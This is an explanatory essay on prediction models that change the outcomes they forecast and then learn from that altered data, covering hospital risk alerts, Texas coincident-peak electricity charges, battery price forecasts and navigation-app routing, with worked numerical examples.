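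Suppose the share of patients treated early is always twice the predicted risk, so a prediction of 40% leads to early treatment for 80%. Successive versions of the model predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and the predictions settle at 28.6%. These are Hardt's equations with a feedback coefficient of −0.4. The final version is accurate for the patients it is used on, but only 57% of them get early treatment, and more go into shock than under the first version. Liley and colleagues describe such a model as predicting its own effect.

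Another example is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A model detects this, and doctors take patients off the drug. If the next training set pairs the original prescriptions with the later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is.

All four premises can fail in practice. Clinicians may ignore alerts, which weakens the loop in proportion to how many they ignore. The treatment may not work, and evidence that intensive care models improve outcomes is scarce, according to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). An alert that changes nothing doesn't distort the data, but there is little reason to have it. The third premise is weaker in hospitals than at the pump company, because hospitals normally record the drugs and fluids they give. But they may not record whether an alert prompted the treatment, and knowing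 who was treated is not enough to work out what their risk would have been without treatment.

The fourth premise can fail for years. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and general practitioners can look it up. Version 3 ran from 2012/13 to 2023 without an update. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3's scores. If those scores led doctors to prevent admissions, version 4 underestimates the risk for patients whose doctors no longer see the old score.

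The same study found that a model trained once, on data up to 2014, performed essentially as well three years later. This suggests that outside drift had little effect on the model's performance. It can't show whether version 3 affected the data, because version 3 was in use throughout, and a steady influence would be present in both the training and the test records.

### False alarms that come true

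An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes it and gives palliative care instead of curative treatment, and the patient dies. The false alarm enters the data as a correct prediction, and the next version of the model raises more alarms like it. A missed death still enters the data as an error, because in this scenario the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

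The researchers simulated this using real records from 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a survivor, the simulation changed the label to "died" with a probability equal to the clinician's trust in the model, which was 100% in some runs and 50% to 90% in others. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm threshold, aiming to flag 20% of the patients who would survive (a 20% false positive rate).

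With full trust in the model, the actual false positive rate kept rising. A simplified example shows why resetting the threshold doesn't help. Suppose the model always ranks patients in the same order and engineers set the threshold using only the latest batch. The first version flags 20% of the survivors, and the database records them as deaths. To flag 20% of those still recorded as survivors, the engineers have to lower the threshold until it flags 36% of the actual survivors. The next two versions flag 49% and 59%.

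The usual measure of a model's quality, the AUC ("area under the curve"), can fail to show this problem at all. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In the simplified version that order never changes, so the AUC stays the same while the false alarms triple. Adam and colleagues found nearly this pattern over 50 updates of a logistic regression, a simple linear model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the AUC fell, and a model from 1997 that was never updated outperformed the one retrained every year.

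The increase in the false positive rate also depended on how the model was updated. The rate rose fastest when each update was a small online adjustment using only the newest batch. It rose most slowly when the researchers used all the data, including the original training set, whose labels the model had not affected. Refitting on just the past year was among the worst options, although an earlier study of the hospital had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system. Discarding old data helps a model adapt to outside changes, but in a feedback loop it may also remove the only labels the model hasn't affected.

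The loop slowed considerably when clinicians trusted the model less. In one variant, their trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose, which helped with one type of model but not with random forests. This variant assumed that clinicians could judge the model against the original, uncorrupted labels, which real clinicians would not have for new patients.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and its results fit that description. With full trust in the model, every 1,000 patients would include 100 real deaths and 180 survivors relabelled as dead in the first round. A hospital would surely notice its mortality rising from 10% to 28%. The simulation is more useful for comparing updating methods than for estimating how fast a real model would deteriorate.

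### Several models in one hospital

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated models that affect each other as well as themselves. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions and two models, one for death and one for acute kidney injury, in the first five days of intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) gives the results:

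| Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The hospital uses the mortality model, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses the kidney model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. It presumably fell because successful treatment puts patients who look very ill into the data as survivors. A model trained on that data is worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive, so it has to flag more survivors to catch the same number of deaths.

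The second and third scenarios are cross-system loops. A model's accuracy can fall when another department switches on a different model, even if the hospital never retrains anything. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no single updating method maintained performance. The researchers recommended simulating the updating strategy at each hospital beforehand and recording when predictions influence decisions, since most of the proposed remedies need that information.

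These treatments are still simulated. The wide ranges suggest that the damage depends heavily on assumptions about how often clinicians act and how well their actions work.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In the ward example, a good model looks bad because patients do well. The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, a medical centre gives the treatment only to those with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

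Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive either way. Before the model, everyone got radiotherapy, and 60 in every 100 patients survived. Once patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it, only 50 survive. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

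A calibration check, which compares predicted with observed rates, would catch the problem at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast-growing group and 30% survived. But if the centre retrains the model, the new version predicts 30%, and the centre still withholds the treatment. Retraining again would not change the predictions. Ten more patients in every hundred now die, although the model's ranking has improved and its probabilities are exactly right.

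Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUC can mean either harm or benefit, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
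| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not improved any treatment decisions, even though stable calibration sounds like a sign of success. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom they have no effect.

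The proofs assume a very simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Most hospitals are somewhere in between, so the table is a poor guide to any particular one. It does show that nobody can tell from the AUC alone whether a model helps or harms patients. The researchers also calculated results for a range of plausible treatment effects, and found harmful models with a rising AUC without making any extreme assumptions.

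Doctors sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. Whether less treatment harms these patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them, which a survival score doesn't estimate.

Balcarcel and colleagues use another hypothetical case to describe how retraining could entrench such a rule. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't see this in its data.

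### Predicting the risk without treatment

An alert is supposed to show a clinician what will happen if nobody intervenes. *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success* (Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a reply to Lenert and colleagues, argues that developers should therefore estimate this "treatment-naïve" risk explicitly. Otherwise a model will classify high-risk patients as low-risk because similar patients got effective treatment in the past.

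The problem exists even before a hospital introduces its first model. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction could have killed some of them. The researchers call such a prediction the risk "under current care", which is valid only while that care continues. QRISK3, a British score that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe statins, has the same weakness, because its developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up.

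Adding treatment to the model as one more feature does not solve this. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, estimates a five-year risk of 15% for one 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. If the user changes the entry to "no medication", the estimate falls to 11%. The medication itself is unlikely to raise her risk. Doctors prescribe it to people who already have health problems, and the model leaves out some of those problems.

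The same thing could easily happen with an alert. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, half of them frail. Without treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would die, and treatment halves both risks. Doctors treat 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the others:

| | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frail | 12 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Not frail | 1 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
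| All | 13 of 50 (26%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

A model that includes treatment but not frailty would estimate the untreated risk at 28%, and the treatment would seem almost useless. If the database includes frailty, the developers can estimate the untreated risk separately for each group and average the two, which gives the correct 40%. If the doctors judged frailty by eye and never wrote it down, no calculation on these records will recover the 40% figure.

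Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment a prediction assumes, use only features measured before the treatment decision, and collect data on the reasons for treatment. Randomised trials avoid the problem of frailty because chance decides who gets treated, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, so developers usually have to combine ordinary records with assumptions that they can't fully test. They also need some untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but a successful alert makes these rare because most of the patients it flags get treated.

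Even a perfect estimate of untreated risk is not always enough to decide whom to treat. In the radiotherapy example, the estimate would be that 70% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% of those with slow-growing ones die within six months without radiotherapy. The centre couldn't tell from these figures who benefits, so it would also need the risk with radiotherapy. A correct model of untreated risk will also look miscalibrated once doctors act on its predictions, so it needs different monitoring from an ordinary forecast.

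### What hospitals have measured so far

Most of the evidence that medical alerts spoil their own training data comes from theory or simulation. Adam and colleagues and Vaid and colleagues used real patient records but simulated the response to the alerts. Neither study followed a hospital that retrained a live model on data from patients the model had affected.

Recent work on live models doesn't fill this gap. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) reports on a model running inside a hospital's records system. The model's AUC was modestly but significantly lower than in the original study, and clinicians acted on its output in some cases. Alerts that saved patients could explain the drop, but so could the different mix of patients, since the original data included outpatients and the new study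 covered surgical inpatients.

Other recent studies test retraining on past records, where nobody acted on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital and tested it on 455,496 later ones, with and without regular retraining. It found substantial drift, none of which the model could have caused. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), weekly retraining gave a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.113, against 0.123 for a model that was never retrained. This is a good argument for frequent retraining when a model only forecasts how many beds a hospital will need, but it offers little evidence about a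 model whose alerts change treatment, because each weekly update would also include a week of altered outcomes.

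## Electricity forecasts that change demand

An electricity forecast reaches thousands of customers at once, whereas a hospital alert mainly affects the patient it is about. Each customer's best response to the forecast depends on what the others do. Economists were debating forecasts of this kind long before anyone retrained a machine-learning model.

### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), was that an authoritative public forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Adjusting the forecast for this effect doesn't obviously help. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a 1965 reply to a critic, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe the problem as an infinite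 regress in which the forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes a new forecast, people react to that one too, and so on.

Grunberg and Modigliani argued in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it, and Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts the same year. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows if the public forecast is P, so the forecast comes true if R(P) = P. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0% and 100%, and R is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then at least one forecast must come true. The outcome can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the graph of R starts on or above the line where forecast and outcome are equal, and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet that line somewhere.

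For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a forecast, but sympathy for the underdog takes away half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 55%. If the forecaster publishes 55% instead, the result is 57.5%, and a forecast of 57.5% leads to 56.25%. The forecasts converge on 56.7%, which comes true, much as retraining can lead to a stable point. But if voters react three times as strongly, the same procedure gives 60%, 45%, 67.5% and 33.75%, moving further each time from 54%, the forecast that would have come true. The 1954 result guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may not find it by repeatedly correcting the last one.

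Later work added other qualifications. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

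The assumption that demand changes continuously with the forecast is restrictive for electricity, because customers often either switch a machine off or leave it on. Suppose demand will reach 82 gigawatts (GW) if nobody reacts, and customers switch off 5 GW whenever the public forecast is 80 GW or more. Any forecast of at least 80 GW then leads to demand of 77 GW, and any lower forecast leads to demand of 82 GW, so no forecast comes true.

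*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can still be right on average in such cases by choosing forecasts partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could publish a figure just above 80 GW on 40% of such days and just below it on the rest. Demand would be 77 GW on the first group of days and 82 GW on the second, which averages 80 GW, although each forecast would be wrong by 2 or 3 GW. The forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance, only to observe the outcomes that follow different forecasts. The paper also proved that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of average accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

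### A charge for using power at the peak

Grid companies have to build enough power lines to meet the highest demand, even if it lasts only a few minutes a year. Many therefore charge large customers according to their coincident peak, which is the customer's demand when the whole system peaks.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, identifies the 15-minute interval with the highest demand in each month from June to September. A large customer's share of demand in those four intervals determines its transmission charges for the following year. The 2025 rate was $68.55 per kilowatt, according to a consultants' report in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026), a paper for ERCOT's board. At that rate, a factory that uses 100 megawatts in all four intervals owes about $6.9 million. It could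 avoid the whole charge by switching off for those four intervals, one hour in total, if it knew in advance when they would occur.

Nobody knows for certain which hour was the peak until the month is over, so customers rely on forecasts and treat a predicted peak as a signal to switch off. *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT's 4CP Program* (Grid Status, 2024) shows how strong the incentive to respond can be. Grid Status has a financial interest because it sells peak estimates, but its arithmetic is easy to check. At the 2023 rate of about $67 per kilowatt, avoiding the charge on one megawatt saved $67,000. If an hour offline costs a Bitcoin miner $72 per megawatt, the miner could switch off unnecessarily for 930 hours before its losses exceeded that saving, so it would still come out ahead by stopping for several hours every day of the summer. A steelworks with a valuable order to finish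 has to be more selective because stopping costs it more.

Missing the peak costs far more than a false alarm, so grid operators tend to issue too many warnings. Dowling and Zhang (2019), in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, note that frequent warnings make customers' responses less efficient and eventually tire them out. They also distinguish large customers, who can affect the system's peak, from small ones, who can't. In 2018, 40% of the 130 customers in ERCOT's scheme each used less than a tenth of the difference between the year's highest and second-highest demand. A customer that small can treat the peak as independent of its own use, but many small customers following the same forecast can shift the peak together.

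### Two hours on a hot afternoon

Suppose forecast demand is 80 GW for the hour ending at 5 pm, which grid operators call hour 17, and 78 GW for hour 18. Customers have 5 GW of flexible demand in each hour and can move some or all of it to the other hour.

| What customers do | Hour 17 | Hour 18 | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move nothing | 80 GW | 78 GW | Hour 17 |
| Move 5 GW out of hour 17 | 75 GW | 83 GW | Hour 18 |
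| Move 5 GW out of hour 18 | 85 GW | 73 GW | Hour 17 |
| Move 1 GW out of hour 17 | 79 GW | 79 GW | Both |

If everyone acts on the forecast that demand will peak in hour 17, it peaks in hour 18 instead, at 83 GW. This is 3 GW more than if nobody had reacted, and the customers who shifted their use pay for it. If the forecaster learns from this and names hour 18 the next day, everyone shifts the other way, and demand peaks at 85 GW in hour 17. A model that repeated the previous day's peak hour would alternate between the two and be wrong every day.

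If these customers move only 1 GW, demand reaches 79 GW in both hours. That is the lowest peak they can achieve, and the forecast of hour 17 can still be correct, but only as a tie. But a forecast of a single peak hour gives customers no reason to stop at 1 GW.

A probability forecast could do better, because it can change gradually. Suppose customers move all 5 GW out of hour 17 if the forecaster is certain that it will be the peak, nothing if the chance is 50%, and amounts in proportion between the two. A forecast of 60% would then move exactly 1 GW. If chance variation in the difference between the two hours has a standard deviation of 1 GW, the forecast that comes true is about 59%. It moves 0.9 GW, which leaves hour 17 slightly higher on average, so hour 17 is the peak 59% of the time. The response is now continuous, as the 1954 argument requires. But this depends on customers reacting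 in proportion to the forecast, and a Bitcoin miner who can cheaply switch off in both hours has no reason to.

### What happened in Texas and Ontario

On 19 June 2023, ERCOT forecast that demand would reach 82,400 MW the next day. Jeff Billo, its director of operations planning, later described what happened in an article for the Energy Systems Integration Group. At 5 pm on 20 June, demand was 79,333 MW, about 3,100 MW below the forecast, and had just started to fall. Cryptocurrency miners had cut their consumption from 1,800 MW earlier in the day to 400 MW. ERCOT's operational forecasts didn't account for such cuts at the time.

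The day doesn't prove that the forecast was self-defeating, meaning that it became less accurate because people acted on it. The miners' cut was less than half of the shortfall, and Billo notes that Houston and Dallas were slightly cooler than forecast. The wholesale price was $4,773 per megawatt-hour (MWh), close to the $5,000 cap, so almost any flexible customer had a reason to switch off, whether or not it expected a peak.

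The timing of some customers' response does suggest that the transmission charge mattered. By 7:10 pm the price had risen to $5,000, yet some of the large flexible customers had started to use more power again. Billo found this curious, but it would make sense if the customers thought the peak interval had passed. Households seem to have followed a similar pattern that day. Collins gives ERCOT's estimates for a sample of homes whose suppliers ran programmes using devices such as smart thermostats. These homes used 25% less power than expected between 4 and 5 pm, but only about 3% less between 7 and 8 pm, when the demand not met by wind and solar was highest.

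An ERCOT survey of the summer of 2024, also in Collins, found 24 days on which customers cut their demand by at least 2,500 MW in hour 17. The average cut was 3,509 MW and the largest was 4,949 MW, and most of the reduction came through programmes aimed at the coincident peak. Only four intervals counted towards the transmission charge, so on at least 20 of those days the cuts did nothing to reduce it.

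They also missed one of the four. The official June peak fell on Sunday 30 June, which is not among the 24 days. Grid Status, in *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* (2025), explains that customers generally thought the peak had already come on the 27th. Many large users kept cutting for a few more days, but nearly all ran normally on the Sunday. ERCOT's official measure excludes the power that batteries take from the grid to charge, which was more than 500 MW at the apparent peak on the 27th but only 63 MW on the 30th. With that power subtracted, demand was 230 MW higher on the Sunday, although the Sunday interval ranked only 33rd in the real-time figures that customers had been watching.

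This is the clearest example here of a self-defeating belief about the peak. Customers thought the peak had passed, so they stopped cutting their electricity use, and their extra demand helped create a higher one. A few Bitcoin sites were each large enough to have moved the official peak to another day on their own. The customers' forecast caused only part of the mistake. There was also a cross-system loop, in which battery operators' decisions changed which interval other companies needed to predict.

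Responses used to be much smaller. Zarnikau and Thal (2013), in *The response of large industrial energy consumers to four coincident peak (4CP)*, found that the largest industrial customers in Texas reduced their consumption by up to 4% during peak intervals, usually for two or three hours. They found no noticeable response in some of these intervals and attributed this to the difficulty of predicting the peak. Cryptocurrency miners, who were rare on the grid before 2022, can cut a far larger share of their demand.

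Ontario has a similar scheme. Its grid operator reported 1,200 MW of demand response in 2021 (IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative Update*, 2022). In May 2022 it began publishing peak-hour values within 60 minutes of the end of each hour, so its customers should be less likely to repeat the Texans' mistake of June 2024. They still have to guess whether demand will be higher in a later hour. Earlier studies of the Ontario scheme found that even with the best prediction methods, customers had to cut demand ten or more times to be sure of avoiding certain peaks.

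### Forecasting what "the market thinks"

ERCOT has since started to forecast the response itself. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes machine-learning models for large flexible customers, mainly cryptocurrency miners. ERCOT trains the models at the start of each day, and they forecast at five-minute intervals for the next two hours and hourly for up to a week.

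For the summer months, the system adds a prediction of the coincident peak. ERCOT combines this month's demand so far, the forecast for the next week and last year's demand, and picks out the 11 highest days. If any of these lies in the coming week, ERCOT assumes that customers will behave as they did on past days with a strong response. According to Butler's slides, the aim is to predict when "the market thinks" the peak will occur, which may not be when it does occur. This makes sense because customers switch off when they expect a peak, even if they are wrong.

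It also brings back the regress. Suppose demand would be 82 GW without any response, and ERCOT correctly predicts that customers will cut 3 GW. If it publishes a forecast of 79 GW, some customers may conclude that demand won't be unusually high and decide not to cut their use. ERCOT can avoid this by keeping the forecast private, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and using it only to decide how much generation to have ready. In June 2025 ERCOT was planning to add the model to its operators' tools, which would be such a use. But ERCOT also publishes forecasts of total demand, and customers can react to those.

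### Simulated customers and shared alerts

Field data can't easily show what would have happened if customers had received different forecasts. Two recent studies used game theory and simulation instead.

In *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving*, Chen, Sethuraman and Xu (2025) modelled two groups of customers who can shift demand between two periods at a cost. They proved that the groups reach a stable outcome in which the peak is about as low as a central controller could make it. But the groups may divide this shifting inefficiently, so the total cost can be higher than under central control. When this happens, the extra cost increases with the customers' flexibility and the differences in their costs. The model assumes that each group can observe the other's demand, and the proof of stability assumes that they adjust gradually.

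In the two-hour example too, customers overshoot if they all react at once. If they shift their electricity use in small steps and check after each step which hour has higher demand, they stop when both hours are near 79 GW.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of overshooting in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, using data from ERCOT's peak day in 2023. They assumed 5,000 MW of flexible demand and let customers revise their plans every 15 minutes. Each customer responded either to what the others had just done or to the average of everything the others had done so far, depending on the run.

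| How customers responded | Average change in the peak | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the others' latest choices | −2.15% | +1.08% |
| To the average of the others' past choices | −5.53% | −4.91% |

In the worst case for short-sighted customers, the charge meant to lower the peak raised it by about 1%, or some 900 MW on a system of ERCOT's size. This happened when customers could raise their demand in any interval to at most 20% above its usual level, which left them little room to spread out the demand they had moved. Averaging helped because customers no longer all moved their demand to the same interval.

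Zhang and colleagues then simulated a company that sends every customer the same ranking of the eight intervals most likely to contain the peak. Customers shut down completely in the top two and partly in some of the others, and shifted that demand to the cheapest hours. The original peak fell, but new ones appeared near the ranked intervals, an effect known as herding.

A second simulated company ranked the intervals by what demand would be if everyone followed the first alert. This improved the result, but the peak fell furthest when some customers followed each company. In the two-hour example, the first company names hour 17. The second expects everyone to leave hour 17, so it names hour 18. If 60% of the flexible demand follows the first company and 40% follows the second, 3 GW moves from hour 17 to hour 18 and 2 GW moves from hour 18 to hour 17, which leaves both hours at 79 GW. But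 if everyone switches to the second company because its forecasts are better, all 5 GW moves to hour 17, and demand there peaks at 85 GW.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators could publish smoothed probabilities instead of naming a few intervals. That advice depends on customers responding roughly as they do in the simulation, where they are identical and moving demand costs them nothing beyond differences in energy prices. Real customers differ from one another, which may prevent some of the herding. The simulations are evidence that shared alerts can cause new peaks, but they don't show whether this has happened in Texas.

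### Demand that no meter records

Electricity meters record what customers use after they have reacted to a forecast. When engineers retrain a demand model on those readings, the model learns that reaction along with the effects of heat and time of day.

Suppose that on a certain kind of hot day, customers would use 82 GW if they didn't react to the forecast. They switch off 0.6 GW for each gigawatt forecast above 77 GW. The first forecast is 82 GW, so they cut 3 GW and the meters show 79 GW. If the engineers train the next version on that day, it forecasts 79 GW. Customers then cut only 1.2 GW, and demand is 80.8 GW. With further retraining, the forecasts eventually settle at 80.1 GW, following Hardt's equations with a feedback coefficient of −0.6. The forecasts are then accurate, but no recent reading shows the 82 GW that customers would use without a forecast.

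That figure matters if the reaction might stop. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires the state's utility commission to review the four-peak charge and amend its transmission charge rules by 31 December 2026. If the new rules remove the reason to switch off at 5 pm, a model trained on past summers could underestimate demand at that hour by several gigawatts.

The operator can try to estimate the missing demand and add it back. This is fairly easy for a Bitcoin mine, which normally runs at a steady rate, so its morning consumption is a good guide to what it would have used in the afternoon. It is harder for a house with air conditioning, whose demand rises with the heat. ERCOT estimates a baseline for such homes and subtracts their actual use. The best comparison would be an equally hot afternoon on which nobody reacted, but such afternoons can become rare.

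Failing to add back the demand that customers cut can also change which days look dangerous. Suppose demand would have reached 82 GW one day but customers cut 4 GW, while a milder day reached 79 GW with no cuts. The records show 78 GW and 79 GW, so the milder day ranks higher. ERCOT's method of picking the 11 highest days could misrank days this way because it uses recorded demand from the current and previous year. Butler describes scaling last year's figures to allow for growth, but not adding back the demand that customers had cut.

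Researchers face the same problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 data already contain some responses to the coincident-peak charge, and assume that these are too small to change the overall pattern of demand. That assumption simplifies the simulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the cuts of several thousand megawatts that ERCOT estimated for the following summer.

### Batteries and price forecasts

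Price forecasts can make themselves wrong in the same way. A battery owner makes money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. This takes planning, because an owner who empties the battery by 7 pm has nothing left to sell at 8 pm.

Suppose a forecast predicts a price of $200 per MWh at 8 pm and $170 at 9 pm, and each gigawatt of battery supply lowers the price in that hour by $30. If the owners of 5 GW of batteries all believe the forecast and can each discharge for only one hour, they all choose 8 pm. The 8 pm price then falls to $50, while the 9 pm price stays at $170. If 3 GW had discharged at 8 pm and 2 GW at 9 pm, the price would have been $110 in both hours. A forecast of $110 for both hours would give the owners no reason to prefer either, so it would come true only if they happened to split that way.

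Price forecasts matter less to customers who can react immediately. According to Collins, cryptocurrency miners in West Texas respond little to prices below about $50 per MWh, but clearly use less power as prices rise above $88, and they seem to do so almost as soon as the price changes. Price and demand forecasts still depend on each other, because anyone forecasting prices has to predict what the miners will do, and Butler reports that accurate price forecasts improve predictions of their demand.

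The usual methods assume that prices affect demand but not the reverse. *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization* (Saez-Gallego and Morales, 2016) used past prices and consumption to estimate how much a group of buildings values each additional unit of electricity. It then predicted that the group would buy every unit worth more to it than the current price, within upper and lower limits. This worked well on simulated buildings with heat pumps. But the method takes the price as given, which is reasonable for a few buildings and much less so for a group large enough to affect the price. Zhang and colleagues also assume that flexible customers don't affect energy prices.

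Batteries in Texas are already large enough to affect the data that other forecasters use. According to Grid Status, they drew 600 MW or less in 90% of their charging intervals in the first half of June 2024. A year later, that threshold was 1,600 MW. Solar power keeps prices low on many summer afternoons, so batteries often charge just as total demand peaks and sell the power after sunset. A model trained on earlier summers would therefore predict too little afternoon demand and too high an evening price. The loop is plausible, and the growth in charging is well documented, but none of these studies measured how much a price forecast changed the price it predicted.

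## Navigation apps that learn from traffic they have steered

A navigation app predicts how long each route will take, and many drivers use those predictions to choose a route. As with electricity forecasts, acting on a prediction can make it wrong, because traffic slows when many drivers take the road that looked fast. The app then collects the new speeds from drivers' phones and adds them to its records.

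Three claims about navigation apps are easy to confuse: that they change traffic, that they make it worse, and that they learn from traffic they have changed.

A Google Maps error in September 2026 provides some of the clearest evidence that navigation apps change traffic. The app showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. According to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026), it sent drivers onto a single-track country road, and the traffic paralysed three Perthshire villages for a whole weekend. Some residents couldn't leave their homes.

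Whether apps make traffic worse depends on what they are compared with. Traffic may move faster with an app than when drivers choose routes by habit, but still slower than if a planner assigned every car a route.

The way navigation apps work almost directly implies that they learn from traffic they have changed. Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* that the app uses current and historical traffic trends to choose routes. Wang (2026), in *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*, describes a mix of live information from users and historical data from governments. If the app's advice changes the traffic, some of that change must end up in the data. It is much harder to say how much this distorts the app's predictions.

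### Two routes and a thousand drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel between the same two towns every morning. Route A takes 10 + n/100 minutes if n drivers use it, and route B takes 15 + n/100. If 750 drivers take A and 250 take B, both routes take 17.5 minutes. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, which means no driver can save time by switching. If someone moved from A to B, the trip would take 17.51 minutes.

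Now suppose that every driver follows an app that recommends whichever route was faster the day before.

| Day | Drivers on A | Time on A | Time on B | Recommendation for the next day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | B |
| 2 | 0 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | A |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | B |

The trips average 22.5 minutes, five more than at equilibrium. From the second day on, the recommended route takes 10 minutes longer than it did the day before.

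More data would not solve this. If the app compares the average times over all past days, it ends up sending everyone to A on about three days in four, and both averages approach the equilibrium time of 17.5 minutes. But every driver's trip takes 20 minutes on most days and 25 on the others, an average of 21.25.

### Swings with perfect information

Real drivers set out at different times, so an app can send later drivers another way. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) studies whether this prevents the swings. In its model, the app knows the current traffic exactly, and the share of drivers choosing a road grows in proportion to how much faster that road is than the average.

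They prove that the swings can continue on two identical parallel roads if both are congested, so that each lets cars out at its maximum rate however many are queueing. Let r be the share of drivers who choose the first road, z the amount by which traffic is denser on the second road than on the first, and λ the rate at which cars arrive. Then

dz/dt = λ(1 − 2r) and dr/dt = r(1 − r)z.

Traffic is in balance when r = 0.5 and z = 0. Suppose the first road has the longer queue. Drivers increasingly choose the second road until the two queues are equal. Their preference for the second road is strongest at that point, so its queue becomes the longer one and the process reverses. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of drivers are choosing the same road when the queues are equal.

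The proof uses the fact that the quantity z²/2 − λ ln(r(1 − r)) stays constant over time, so the traffic keeps returning to the same states and never settles. The published version of this formula has one sign wrong.

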